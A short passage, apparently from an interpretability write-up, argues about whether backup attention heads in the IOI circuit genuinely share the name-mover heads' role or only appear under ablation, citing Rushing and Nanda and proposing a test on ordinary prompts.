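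The two explanations are partly compatible. A head that becomes active because a task is unfinished still forms an OR relation with the head that usually does the task, even if training never selected it as a backup. The relation would be an artefact of the experiment only if the backup head never did the task without an ablation. Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI backups move names on more general text, which is evidence that their roles overlap with the name-movers' in the undamaged model. A stronger test would be to collect ordinary prompts on which the name-movers are inactive and measure how often the backups supply the name.
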